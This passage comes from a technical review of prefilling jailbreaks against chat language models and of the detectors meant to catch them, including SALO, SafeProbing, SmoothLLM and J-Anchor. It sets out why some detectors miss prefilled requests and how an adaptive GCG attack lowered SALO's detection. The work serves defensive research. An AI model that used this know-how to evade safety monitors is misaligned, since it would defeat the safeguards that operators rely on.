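For the remaining prompts, it estimates how sharply the refusal loss changes when the prompt changes slightly. It adds a small random vector to the embedding of every token in the prompt (the vector that represents the token at the model's input), samples new replies and repeats this with $P$ different vectors:

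$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \frac{f\big(e(x) \oplus \mu u_i\big) - f\big(e(x)\big)}{\mu}\, u_i.$$

Here $e(x)$ is the matrix of embeddings, $u_i$ is a random vector, $\mu$ is a small step size, and $\oplus$ means adding the same vector to every token's embedding. The detector flags the prompt if the length of $g(x)$ exceeds a threshold, which the operator sets using harmless prompts. It needs up to $N(P+1)$ replies per prompt, but no gradients of the model's weights.

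Hu, Chen and Ho found that the refusal loss changes more sharply around malicious prompts than around harmless ones. The malicious prompts in their plots of this effect had GCG suffixes, according to TrustSafeAI's project page. Across six attacks on Vicuna 7B, Gradient Cuff reduced the average success rate from 76.7% to 25.7%.

How a prefill would affect Gradient Cuff depends on where the sampled replies begin. If the detector ignores the prefill and samples complete replies to the user's message, it handles a prefilled request like a direct one. The refusal check should then reject nearly all such requests on Qwen and Llama, and probably fewer on Mistral, which refuses direct requests less often.

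If the replies continue from the prefill, refusals become rarer and more requests pass the refusal check. The gradient check may then fail too. If the model never refuses, even after the small changes to the embeddings, every estimate of $f$ is 1, so every difference is 0 and the gradient is 0. Even if each reply had a 1% chance of being a refusal, about 90% of the estimates based on ten replies would include no refusals.

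Gradient Cuff should miss the most effective prefills but could have a better chance of catching those that work only some of the time. If the model still refuses 30% of the time, the refusal loss is 0.7 and the request passes the refusal check, but a small change to the embeddings might alter the refusal rate noticeably. Random variation between samples would also add to the estimated gradient. If $p$ is the probability of refusal, the variance of $f$ is $p(1-p)/N$, which is zero when the model always or never refuses and largest when it refuses half the time.

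These are predictions from the method's formulas. *Gradient Cuff* tested GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, Base64 encoding and translation into other languages, none of which fixes the opening of the reply.

### SafeQuant

According to Sheta and colleagues' review of related detectors, SafeQuant applies GradSafe's idea to quantised gradients, in which each number is rounded to one of a limited set of values. This rounding leaves a coarser pattern to compare.

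The likely effect of a prefill on SafeQuant depends on how SafeQuant rounds the gradient. If the rounding adjusts to the gradient's size or keeps only the signs, a smaller gradient in the same direction produces the same pattern, and SafeQuant would share GradSafe's main weakness. A prefill that makes content words more likely than refusals would still change the direction.

Rounding to fixed values would also turn small gradient entries into zeros. With steps of 0.1, entries of 0.3 and -0.2 keep their values. If a prefill makes "Sure" so likely that the gradient shrinks tenfold, they become 0.03 and -0.02, and both round to zero. Hu and colleagues' explanation, which fails for a plain cosine similarity with "Sure" as the only target, would then be correct for SafeQuant. Both effects are predictions; none of the comparisons by Hu, Sheta, Xin and their colleagues includes SafeQuant.

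### Gradient-Controlled Decoding

Gradient-Controlled Decoding, the two-word detector by Chiniya and colleagues, flags a request only when the scores for both "Sure" and "Sorry" are high. It should therefore miss at least as many prefilled requests as it would using only the "Sure" score at the same threshold.

When the detector flags a prompt, it starts the reply with one or two refusal tokens, such as the start of "Sorry, I can't", and the model generates the rest. This is itself a prefill, which the operator adds instead of the attacker. It guarantees a refusal only at the start of the reply, whatever the sampling settings.

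A prefilling attacker also wants to control the start of the reply. If the operator's software replaces the attacker's opening with the refusal, the model no longer sees a compliant start, and the attack loses its main advantage. If the software instead adds the refusal after the attacker's text, the reply agrees and then apologises, and models may well continue it differently than they would a clean refusal. In both cases, the software inserts the refusal only if the detector has flagged the request, so the refusal can't make up for missed detections.

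The detector should work much better if it reads only the user's message. When Chiniya and colleagues tested it with five models, from Llama 2 7B to Qwen3-8B, it flagged between 98.3% and 99.8% of plain AdvBench requests.

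## What the model still represents after a prefill

A prefill does not change the hidden states over the user's message, because causal attention lets each position take in information only from itself and earlier positions.

Each layer of the model updates the hidden state at every position in two steps. The attention step adds information from other positions, and the feed-forward step then transforms each position separately. Leaving out some scaling, one attention head in layer $l$ adds this sum at position $i$:

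$$a_i^l = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_{ij}^l\, V^l h_j^{l-1}.$$

Here $h_j^{l-1}$ is the hidden state at position $j$ in the layer below, $V^l$ is a weight matrix, and $\alpha_{ij}^l$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. At the input, each hidden state depends only on its own token. Because the sum stops at $i$, later tokens can't affect position $i$ in the first layer or, by the same reasoning, in any layer above it.

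Like a prefill, a GCG suffix comes after the request, so it doesn't change the request's hidden states. AutoDAN can change them because it can put text before the request.

The model can still attend to the unchanged hidden states while it generates the reply, so it has access to the same evidence of harm as before, but it complies with the request.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

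Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a model can represent a request as harmful without preparing to refuse it. They read the hidden states of three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token before the reply.

At each position, they averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which average the model's mistakes were closer to, using the score

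$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}).$$

At the last token of the instruction, the hidden states for harmful requests that the model accepted were mostly closer to the harmful average, and those for harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless average. At the last template token, both groups were closer to the opposite average. The hidden state there reflected whether the model was about to refuse, regardless of whether the request was harmful.

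The template tokens seem to help form the refusal. When Zhao and colleagues left out the tokens after the instruction, Llama 3 8B refused 58.9% of harmful AdvBench requests instead of 96.0%. The other two models' refusal rates fell by about 15 and 17 percentage points.

One experiment tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects by adding a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, the model normally answered "No". Pushing its hidden states in the harmfulness direction changed many of these answers to "Certainly", while pushing them in the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". If both directions had carried the same information, they should have changed the answers in the same way.

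Zhao and colleagues tested GCG suffixes, persuasive rewordings and jailbreak templates, but not prefills. Suffixes and templates generally weakened the refusal signal but often left the harmfulness signal high, whereas persuasive rewordings sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal too. Unlike these attacks, a prefill comes after both positions where the researchers read the signals, so it leaves even the refusal signal at the last template token intact. The model uses that signal to predict the first word of the reply, but the software discards the prediction and inserts the attacker's word.

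### Which hidden states can trigger a refusal

Hu and colleagues used causal tracing, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another, to look for the places in a prompt where refusal starts. They ran a model on a harmful question such as "How to make a bomb?" and stored its hidden states. Then they ran it on "How to make a cake?" and overwrote the hidden states at one position, across three neighbouring layers, with the stored ones. If the model refused the cake question, the copied states were enough to cause a refusal.

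Copying the states from before the word "bomb" had no effect because the two questions are identical up to that point. Across 40 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, copying the states at the harmful word triggered refusals, but the strongest effect in the middle layers came from the tokens right after it. At later positions, the effect weakened and moved to deeper layers, then partly recovered at the last token.

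A larger test used 160 pairs on two 3-billion-parameter models. On Llama-3.2-3B, copying the state just after the harmful word caused a refusal in more than 60% of pairs at the best layer, compared with about 30% for the last token. When Hu and colleagues copied six tokens at once, copying from the end of the prompt worked slightly better. They attribute this to the short prompts, in which the last six tokens usually include the ones just after the harmful word.

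The last token's state may hold as much information about refusal as earlier states, even though copying it has a weaker effect. After the copy, the remaining layers at that position still attend to a prompt about cake, which may undo some of the change. A state copied into an earlier position can influence every position after it.

Causal tracing shows that a hidden state is sufficient for refusal but not that it is necessary, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Testing necessity would mean copying hidden states from a harmless prompt into the harmful one and checking whether the refusal disappears. The traced prompts had no prefills, but causal attention guarantees that adding one doesn't change these states, and Hu and colleagues built their detector, SALO, to detect them.

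### Refusal fades along the prefill

A prefill can change hidden states only in the reply. Yang and colleagues measured signals of refusal and harmfulness there, token by token, using the Jacobian lens. This tool, by Gurnee and colleagues, estimates the average effect of a middle-layer hidden state on the model's final layer and converts this into scores for words.

Yang and colleagues listed words associated with refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and words associated with harm, such as "illegal" and "dangerous". With the lens, they found the directions in each layer that correspond to these words. They then compared each hidden state with harmless text:

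$$z = \frac{c - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the hidden state and one of the directions, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that cosine over 500 harmless prompts and their replies. A score of 0 is the mean for harmless text, and a score of 3 is three standard deviations above that mean.

The harmfulness and refusal signals both weakened as the model processed the prefill, but refusal weakened faster. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal had fallen to about its level for harmless text, while the harmfulness signal remained above its own harmless level and stayed detectable as the model continued the answer. The refusal signal recovered more strongly during generation when an attack failed. Yang and colleagues call the faster loss of refusal "refusal-state erosion" and plot it, but don't state how much faster refusal fades.

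This fits the explanation that GradSafe fails because the words of a harmful answer replace refusals as the likely alternatives to "Sure". If the software puts "Sure" after the prefill, GradSafe computes its gradient from a prediction made where the refusal signal has faded. The support is indirect because Yang and colleagues measured hidden states, not gradients.

Part of the fading may also come from the wording of the prefill. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a July 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Alex Kwon, measured the hidden state at the start of the reply along a direction for harm. On the same harmful requests, the average was 2.80 when the model was free to refuse, 0.22 after a compliant prefill, and -0.82 after the harmless opening "Here's a fun fact:". Kwon therefore treats the drop as reflecting the text at that position rather than as a clean measurement of lost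 refusal. Yang and colleagues calibrated their scores on ordinary replies to harmless requests, which doesn't rule out an effect of wording. Measuring their signals after a harmful request with a neutral prefill would test for one.

### The attack depends on the start of the reply

Kwon tested causes more directly, mostly on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A short compliant prefill cut this model's refusals from 100% to 3%. A probe trained to recognise harm at the last token of the prompt gave an average score of 0.975 to the harmful requests that the model now answered, and 0.055 to harmless requests. Kwon points out that the prefill couldn't have changed these scores. But the attack succeeded on requests the model had clearly represented as harmful, so a weak representation of harm can't explain the compliance.

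Results on XSTest suggest that Kwon's probe recognises harm rather than upcoming refusals. It might have learned to recognise refusals because Zhao and colleagues found that the end of the prompt mainly encodes refusal rather than harm. But although the model refused 59% of XSTest's safe prompts that merely sound dangerous, the probe gave them an average score of only 0.23.

The evidence of harm still has some influence when the prefill is weak. With a less committed opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. The probe's score separated the refused requests from the answered ones with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer.

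Kwon then tried to restore refusal by adding the harm direction to the hidden states in one layer during the reply. The experiment covered 22 tokens, 4 from the prefill and 18 that the model generated:

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| First half of the 22 tokens | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| All 22 tokens | 41% |

The "first half" therefore means 11 tokens, not half of a full answer. Adding the direction at the prefill's own positions was essential to restoring refusal. In a later check, adding it only to the generated tokens restored refusal in at most 3% of cases.

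Disturbing the hidden states can also bring back refusals by itself, so these experiments need controls. In a related test at the same layer, the harm direction restored 48% of refusals, while random directions of the same length restored 14% on average. When Kwon replaced the entire hidden state at the start of the reply with an average from harmful requests, the model refused 100% of the time, but it refused just as often with an average from harmless requests. Apparently, interrupting the compliant text was enough to make the model refuse.

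Kwon got a cleaner result by adding the average difference between the hidden states of a normal refusal and those of an attacked reply. Over the first half, this restored refusal on 74% of requests that Kwon had not used to calculate the difference, while random changes of the same size did not restore refusal on any.

### Blocking attention to the prefill

In another experiment, Kwon stopped the first nine generation steps from attending to the prefill. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 3% to 24%. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt left refusals at about 1%, and blocking attention to the prefill later in the reply left them at 4%. The change was specific to harmful requests, since refusals of harmless ones rose only from 0% to 4%.

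Most attacks still did not end in a refusal, partly because the block comes too late to affect the first generated token, which the model predicts from the hidden state at the end of the prefill. The experiment therefore tests only what keeps the model complying once it has started.

The prefill might keep the model complying by suppressing a safety mechanism, or the model might simply be continuing the prefill as it would any other text. To tell these apart, Kwon repeated the test on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has no safety training to suppress. Blocking early attention to the prefill reduced the share of replies with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control block left it at 64%. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results.

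Ordinary text continuation therefore seems to explain most of the attack's effect, and safety training adds a smaller one. When the block made compliant words less likely, the safety-trained model moved about 24% of the lost probability to refusal words, compared with 3% for the base model. This is consistent with safety training being shallow, and it helps explain why harmfulness can stay readable. The attack works by giving the model a different text to continue, so it doesn't have to remove that signal.

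### No single component controls refusal

Kwon also looked for a single part of the model that controls whether it refuses. Switching off each of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one at a time, never reduced refusals, and neither did switching off the whole attention step in a middle layer. Removing attention from the first layer stopped the refusals, but only because the model produced gibberish.

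The search for a single direction that controls refusal also failed. On the 70 requests with the weaker prefill, the best single direction separated refusals from compliance with an AUROC of 0.73, while a probe using the full hidden state reached about 0.85. Adding the refusal direction under the strong attack restored almost no refusals. Arditi and colleagues had found that one direction controls refusal, but they studied requests without a prefilled reply.

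Seventy requests are few for a probe with so many inputs. In SmolLM2-1.7B, unlike in the other models, a single direction did as well as the full probe. Kwon didn't test individual feed-forward neurons or the features that sparse autoencoders (tools that split hidden states into many simpler components) can extract, so a compact mechanism could still exist among them.

This result fits Hu and colleagues' causal tracing better than it might seem. If several places can each trigger a refusal, the model may still refuse when one is removed. But a detector that relies on one reading can still fail if an attack changes only that reading.

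### Restoring refusal with J-Anchor

J-Anchor, the defence by Yang and colleagues, adds refusal back throughout the prefill and the rest of the reply. If its refusal and harmfulness readings from just before the reply are close to those of harmless requests, it does nothing. Otherwise it sets a target for each refusal direction:

$$z^{*} = \rho \,\max(z_R, z_H).$$

Here $z_R$ is the score on that refusal direction before the reply, $z_H$ is the harmfulness score, and $\rho$ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. During the prefill, J-Anchor raises any refusal score below its target to that target. During generation, it does so only when the score falls below its original level.

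With $\rho = 3$, a request that scored 2 on both signals would get a target of 6, so J-Anchor pushes refusal well above its original level. Its success shows that a strong push towards refusal works during a prefill, but not that restoring refusal to its original level would be enough.

The table gives attack success rates on StrongREJECT. For the last two columns, Yang and colleagues used random directions instead of refusal directions, with the same rule for deciding when to act.

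| Model | J-Anchor, short prefill | J-Anchor, 500 tokens | Random, short prefill | Random, 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 0.3% | 49.5% | 80.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 45.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 11.5% | 34.5% | 53.0% |

Without a defence, at least 65% of the short prefills and 90% of the long ones succeeded. On three models, the refusal directions clearly worked better than random ones. On Gemma, random directions worked almost as well, much as harmless hidden states restored refusal in Kwon's test. The comparison counts only successful attacks, so it can't distinguish refusals by Gemma from incoherent text.

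J-Anchor caused few extra refusals of safe XSTest prompts. The rate stayed at 7.6% on Llama and rose by 0.4 to 4 points on the other models. These prompts had no prefill, so the test doesn't cover the JSON and role-play openings that customers use. J-Anchor checks whether to intervene before it processes the prefill, so a harmless prefill can't trigger it by itself. But if it wrongly intervenes on a harmless request, it could disrupt the reply the customer started.

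### Agreements, differences and model size

In these studies, a model can comply with a request while its hidden states still represent the request as harmful. The studies differ on whether adding refusal back is practical. When Kwon added the harm direction at every position, the model also refused many more harmless requests, and Kwon concluded that operators should use the harm signal for monitoring rather than steering. J-Anchor avoided most of these extra refusals by acting only on requests that already looked harmful and by using several directions across many layers. Its results suggest that Kwon's conclusion applies to simple steering with one direction, not to steering in general.

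The position of the strongest signal also depends on what is measured. Hu and colleagues measured where one copied state could most easily cause a refusal, and found that position just after the harmful word. Zhao and colleagues measured what distinguishes groups of requests, and found the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction and the refusal signal at the end of the template. These findings don't contradict each other, because a state can be easy to read without being the best place to intervene.

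Several of the causal findings come from very small models:

| Finding | Largest model with a supporting test |
|---|---|
| Models comply with requests they represent as harmful | 14 billion parameters |
| Harmfulness and refusal are separate signals | 8 billion |
| Refusal fades faster than harmfulness | At most 8 billion |
| Blocking attention to the prefill reduces harmful content | 7 billion |
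| Blocking attention to the prefill restores refusals | 3.8 billion |
| States after the harmful word beat the last token, over many pairs | 3 billion |
| No single attention head is necessary for refusal | 1.5 billion |

The recovery in refusals did not occur in the safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B. With the prefill in place, this model refused 24% of requests before Kwon blocked early attention to the prefill and 20% afterwards, although the block removed the harmful content that an automatic check could detect. Causal attention works the same way in models of any size, but how clearly the prompt's hidden states mark a request as harmful depends on the model.

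## Which other detectors share the weakness

After a prefill, a model's hidden states over the user's message still contain the evidence that the request is harmful. Whether a detector can use this evidence depends on which positions it reads and how it combines them. Hu and colleagues tested several detectors besides GradSafe and the perplexity filter, with thresholds that 10% of the safe XSTest prompts exceeded. The first figure in each cell is the share of direct requests that the detector flagged, and the second is the share of prefilled requests:

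| Detector | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction at the last token | 50.4% / 42.3% | not reported | 13.3% / 16.9% |
| Linear probe | 99.0% / 96.5% | 98.7% / 68.1% | 93.4% / 87.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 94.4% / 57.9% | 58.1% / 42.9% | 81.7% / 66.5% |
| SALO | 99.0% / 99.4% | 99.0% / 99.4% | 98.3% / 98.8% |

SALO works equally well with and without a prefill. With a prefill, SmoothLLM detects far fewer attacks on all three models, and the linear probe detects far fewer on Mistral. None of these detectors drops from catching nearly 100% of attacks to nearly zero, as GradSafe does.

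### A single position at the end of the text

The refusal direction is the simplest detector in the table. Hu and colleagues averaged the hidden states of unsafe training prompts and those of harmless ones, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction. The score measures how far a new input lies along it:

$$s(x) = \big(z(x) - \mu_{\text{harmless}}\big) \cdot r, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}.$$

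Here $z(x)$ is the representation of the last token in a band of middle layers.

The prefill explains little of this detector's low detection rates on prefilled requests, even though the result looks like GradSafe's failure. The detector already missed most direct requests on Llama and half of them on Qwen. Adding the prefill slightly raised its detection rate on Llama and lowered it by only 8 percentage points on Qwen.

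The detector's AUROC on XSTest was nevertheless 0.90 on Llama and 0.93 on Qwen. The earlier limits on the AUROC imply that a value of 0.90 is compatible with almost any detection rate at this threshold. The requests also came from a different dataset, and a difference between averages includes every way the two training sets differ, such as topic and phrasing. AdvBench consists of commands and XSTest mostly of questions, so a threshold from one may not suit the other.

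A linear probe learns a weight for each element of the hidden state, so it can ignore differences that don't help it classify prompts. On Qwen, its AUROC on XSTest was also 0.93, but it flagged nearly twice as many direct requests as the refusal direction did, and it still flagged most of them after the prefill was added. On Mistral, the prefill lowered its detection rate by 31 percentage points.

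Hu and colleagues do not say which token positions their linear probe uses. If both tests used the same requests and template, the change in the probe's detection rates means that it used at least one position in the reply, either directly or as part of an average.

A reading taken at a single position also depends heavily on the token there. David, Fomin and LeVi found in *Latent Undertow* that an ordinary typo rotated a probe's readout direction by 43° to 56° at the altered token. The disturbance fell below 15% within about ten more tokens. Their experiment tested typos, not prefills, but a prefilling attacker has more control because they choose every token at the end of the scored text.

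The probe in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* avoids this problem by reading the last token before the prefill. It flagged 100% of the harmful AdvBench requests and none of the ordinary, harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Kwon warns that this is "not an empirical detection result", because the prefill can't change the probe's input. The figures show only that the probe can distinguish plain AdvBench requests from Alpaca instructions.

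The same probe did much worse on differently worded prompts. Its average score was 0.97 on AdvBench requests but only 0.49 on unsafe XSTest prompts, and its AUROC on XSTest was 0.79. Training on a mixture of harmful sources made it more sensitive but raised the share of safe XSTest prompts it flagged from 12% to 64%. Reading a position before the reply protects a probe from prefills, but it doesn't make the probe a good detector of harm in general.

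### First-token confidence

*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* introduced Free Jailbreak Detection, which uses the model's next-token prediction instead of its hidden states. It flags a prompt if the most likely first token of the reply has a low probability. The idea is that a jailbreak pulls the model towards both complying and refusing, which makes its first-token prediction less confident.

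This simple version works on some models and fails badly on others. Against AutoDAN, its AUROC was 0.89 on Llama 2 7B but 0.05 on Vicuna 13B, where the model's confidence in its first word was nearly always higher for attacks than for harmless prompts. The full method therefore adds two steps. It puts an encouraging instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." before the prompt, which tends to raise confidence more for harmless prompts than for jailbreaks. It also divides the model's output scores by a temperature before converting them to probabilities.

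The temperature can change which of two inputs looks more confident. In the paper's example, one input has output scores of 10, 9 and 1, and another has scores of 10, 8 and 8. At a temperature of 1, their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79, so the second input looks more confident. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.62 and 0.58, so the first does. With both steps, the AUROC on Vicuna 13B rose to 0.94.

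The main experiments use AutoDAN, a cipher attack and 28 handwritten attacks, which all work through the prompt. For a prefilled request, an operator would have to decide whether the detector measures first-token confidence before or after the prefill. Before the prefill, an aligned model is probably about to refuse, and its confidence may be very high. After the prefill, the model is continuing a fluent sentence, and its confidence may again be very high.

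The invented probabilities in the earlier four-word example illustrate both cases. The top probability was 0.93 for a direct harmful request, 0.90 after a prefill that led to a content word, and 0.45 for a harmless request. A detector that flags low confidence would flag only the harmless request. The added instruction and temperature might correct this, as they did for AutoDAN on Vicuna, but only a test on prefilled requests could confirm it.

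### Random edits to the input

SmoothLLM makes several copies of an input, changes random characters in each one and runs the model on all of them. It treats the input as an attack if enough of the copies lead to refusals. The method works well against GCG suffixes, which often fail when a few characters change.

SmoothLLM caught more prefilled requests than the models refused by themselves, but fewer direct ones:

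| | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests, model's own refusals | 97.9% | 65.0% | 96.9% |
| Direct requests, SmoothLLM | 94.4% | 58.1% | 81.7% |
| Prefilled requests, model's own refusals | 24.8% | 15.0% | 39.8% |
| Prefilled requests, SmoothLLM | 57.9% | 42.9% | 66.5% |

SmoothLLM's edits probably make some direct requests harder to recognise as harmful. On prefilled requests, SmoothLLM's rate is 27 to 33 percentage points higher than the model's own refusal rate, but lower than SmoothLLM's rate on direct requests.

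These results fit best if SmoothLLM's random edits damaged the prefill as well as the user's message. If the software had dropped the prefill, the rates should have matched those for direct requests. If it had edited only the user's message, there would be little reason to expect more refusals. Kwon found that disturbing the model's hidden states at the start of the reply can restore refusals, even if the disturbance is unrelated to harm, and a garbled prefill might have a similar effect.

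Running the model several times could also account for part of the gain. Suppose each copy of an attack has a 25% chance of producing a refusal, regardless of the edits. With ten copies, at least two will produce refusals about 76% of the time, but six or more will do so only about 2% of the time. A low threshold would therefore raise the detection rate even if the edits had no effect. Running the same attack ten times without edits would separate the two effects, although repetition would not help detect attacks that the model never refuses.

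The edits reduce accuracy if the user receives a reply to an edited copy. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared SmoothLLM with the paper's own detector, using the same Qwen and Mistral models. SmoothLLM reduced accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 81% to 42% on Qwen and from 49% to 15% on Mistral. An operator could avoid this loss by using the edited copies only for detection and answering the original input, but would still need the extra runs.

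### How SALO uses every position

SALO (Sparse Activation Localization Operator) takes the hidden states at all token positions from 11 consecutive layers (10 to 20 on Qwen and Mistral, 5 to 15 on Llama). These form a three-dimensional array with axes for hidden-state elements, layers and tokens.

A small neural network with fewer than 20 million parameters then scores the block in four steps:

1. Filters slide over the block, each covering three layers and two, three or five tokens. At every position, a filter produces a high value if the hidden states match a pattern that it has learned.
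2. For each filter, SALO keeps only the highest value anywhere in the block. This is called max-pooling.
3. It joins the highest values from all the filters into one list.
4. A linear classifier turns this list into a score between 0 and 1.

Hu and colleagues trained the network on about 5,500 prompts from two datasets of safe and unsafe text, PKU-SafeRLHF and ToxicChat. They removed prompts longer than 400 tokens and those labelled as jailbreaks in the datasets, and added no examples of GCG, AutoDAN or prefilling. SALO's results on these attacks therefore don't come from training on examples of them.

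Max-pooling gives SALO some protection against prefills by design. Let $H_{j,i}$ be the value of filter $j$ at position $i$. The prefill leaves the values within the prompt unchanged and adds new ones, so the highest value can't fall:

$$v_j(x, \hat{y}) = \max\Big(\max_{i \in x} H_{j,i},\; \max_{i \in \hat{y}} H_{j,i}\Big) \;\ge\; v_j(x).$$

Filter positions that cross from the prompt into the prefill count as part of the prefill here.

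An average, unlike a maximum, falls when a prefill adds low values. Suppose a filter has a value of 6 at one of 12 prompt positions and 0.5 at the other 11, so its average is 0.96. Adding eight prefill positions at 0.5 lowers the average to 0.78, and adding 200 lowers it to 0.53, while the maximum stays at 6.

Even with max-pooling, a prefill can lower SALO's final score, because the linear classifier can give negative weights to filters that indicate harmlessness. Raising the value of such a filter lowers the score. When Hu and colleagues added the prefill in their test, SALO's detection rate rose by about half a percentage point on each model, so this effect was not a problem for the prefix they used.

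### Which part of SALO matters for prefills

Hu and colleagues also tested two simpler versions of SALO on Llama:

| Version | Direct | Prefilled | GCG | AutoDAN | AUROC on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SALO | 98.3% | 98.8% | 85.4% | 100% | 0.948 |
| Filters that cover one layer and one token | 99.0% | 99.2% | 80.0% | 98.0% | 0.953 |
| Average instead of maximum | 92.7% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 0% | 0.902 |

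The version with the smallest filters did as well on prefills as the full version, so the wider filters aren't needed for this attack, although they may help against GCG. The version that averages across positions still caught 96.4% of the prefilled requests. A short prefix adds few positions to the average, whereas AutoDAN adds a lot of text and reduced detection to zero.

Keeping the prompt positions in the calculation seems to matter more for detecting prefills than SALO's other features. Training the same network on only the last position would test this directly. Comparisons with the linear probe and the refusal direction are an imperfect substitute because those methods also differ from SALO in other ways.

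The exact choice of layers made little difference. Hu and colleagues tried three other ranges on Qwen and two on Llama, and SALO caught 97.9% to 99.4% of the prefilled requests on Qwen and 98.1% to 99.2% on Llama. With one narrow range, layers 10 to 15 on Qwen, SALO still caught 97.9% of the prefills, but its AUROC on XSTest fell to 0.86.

SALO did better on prefills than on GCG, where it caught between 85.4% and 96.5% of attacks. The reason may be the position of the template's markers, which close the user's turn and open the assistant's. A GCG suffix comes before these markers and can change the hidden states there, while a prefill comes after them and leaves those states intact. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that the markers help form the refusal, so they may also be useful to a detector.

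### Does SALO detect refusal or harm?

Hu and colleagues say SALO detects a "refusal trajectory", a pattern of activity that builds up as the model prepares to refuse. The results on Mistral suggest that SALO also detects something other than refusal. Mistral refused 65.0% of the direct requests, but SALO flagged 99.0% of them, so at least 34% of the requests were flagged even though Mistral answered them. This is unsurprising because SALO's training labels indicate whether a prompt is harmful, not whether the model refused it.

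The distinction between refusal and harmfulness matters for prefills because refusal fades faster in the reply. A detector that relied only on refusal should do poorly on a model that seldom refuses. SALO's detection rate on prefilled requests was as high on Mistral as on Qwen.

A probe at the end of the prompt would, by design, miss an attack that follows an innocent user message with a harmful prefill. SALO could also detect this attack, because it receives the prefill's hidden states, where the harmful text could activate its filters. Hu and colleagues didn't include such attacks.

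The SALO paper did test an attacker who knows how SALO works. The test used Qwen and 70 AdvBench requests, with GCG suffixes optimised both to jailbreak the model and to lower SALO's score. Detection fell from 98.6% to 84.3%, so 11 suffixes evaded SALO instead of 1. But the optimisation also destroyed the meaning of many prompts, and attack success fell from 25.7% to 7.0%. Only one of the 70 attempts both evaded SALO and produced harmful content.

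This is encouraging but weak evidence about prefills. The optimisation ran for only 50 steps and put most of its weight on evasion. A prefilling attacker would also have an easier task, because the prefill already makes the model comply, leaving only the need to find wording that lowers the detector's score.

### Why detecting every attack can mean little

The baseline that flagged every prefilled request was still useless as a detector, because its AUROC was just below 0.5. It works like the refusal direction at the last token, but first averages the hidden states over all positions. On both Qwen and Llama, it also flagged every GCG and AutoDAN attack. Without any attack, it flagged only 25.8% of the requests on Qwen and 31.7% on Llama.

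The detector was probably reacting to the length or form of the input. If so, it would also flag a harmless request with the same prefill.

Suppose an operator receives 1,000 requests with prefills, and 10 of them are attacks. A detector that flags every prefill catches all 10 attacks but also raises 990 false alarms, so only 1% of its alerts are correct. A detector that catches all 10 attacks and flags 10% of the harmless requests raises 99 false alarms, so about 9% of its alerts are correct.

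There is much better evidence that SALO detects harm, since its AUROC on XSTest was between 0.93 and 0.95. But its false positive rate on harmless prefilled requests is unknown too. Because SALO uses max-pooling, added text can raise a filter's highest value but never lower it, so a long harmless conversation creates more chances for a false positive. XSTest doesn't test this because its prompts are short.

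### Checking the reply during generation

A detector can also check the model after it has written some text. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (not the group that studied harmfulness and refusal separately) noticed that jailbroken models sometimes add a warning after a harmful answer. Their detector, SafeProbing, tests how close the model is to giving such a warning.

At a chosen point in the reply, SafeProbing temporarily adds the words "Note that this is" and computes how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". If $d_1, \dots, d_m$ are the tokens of that continuation and $y_1, \dots, y_t$ is the reply so far, the score is

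$$L_t = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln P(d_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t, \text{Note that this is}, d_1, \dots, d_{i-1}).$$

A low score means that the model assigns the warning a relatively high probability, which is a sign that the warning is appropriate. SafeProbing stops the reply and returns a refusal if the score falls below 2.0, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 14% per token. The warning never appears in the reply.

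Like GradSafe, SafeProbing adds a fixed phrase and measures how well it fits. But SafeProbing's phrase is a comment on existing text, so it suits the middle of a reply better than GradSafe's "Sure".

The wording affects the score a lot. On AutoDAN attacks against Qwen, "illegal and unethical" had an average score of 0.58, compared with 2.28 for "against the law" and 4.39 for "not allowed and harmful". An operator who changed the phrase would need a new threshold.

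In the main experiments, SafeProbing runs at a random 20% of the generation steps. Zhao and colleagues also tried running it at 5% of the steps and only once at the end. The table gives the share of attacks that ended in a safe output. AutoDAN-Turbo develops attack strategies automatically, ReNeLLM puts the request inside another task, and DRA disguises the request so that the model has to reconstruct it.

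| Model and attack | No defence | Check at the end | 5% of steps | 20% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AutoDAN-Turbo | 26.7% | 28.8% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| Qwen, ReNeLLM | 20.4% | 33.1% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| Qwen, DRA | 5.6% | 61.5% | 93.3% | 95.6% |
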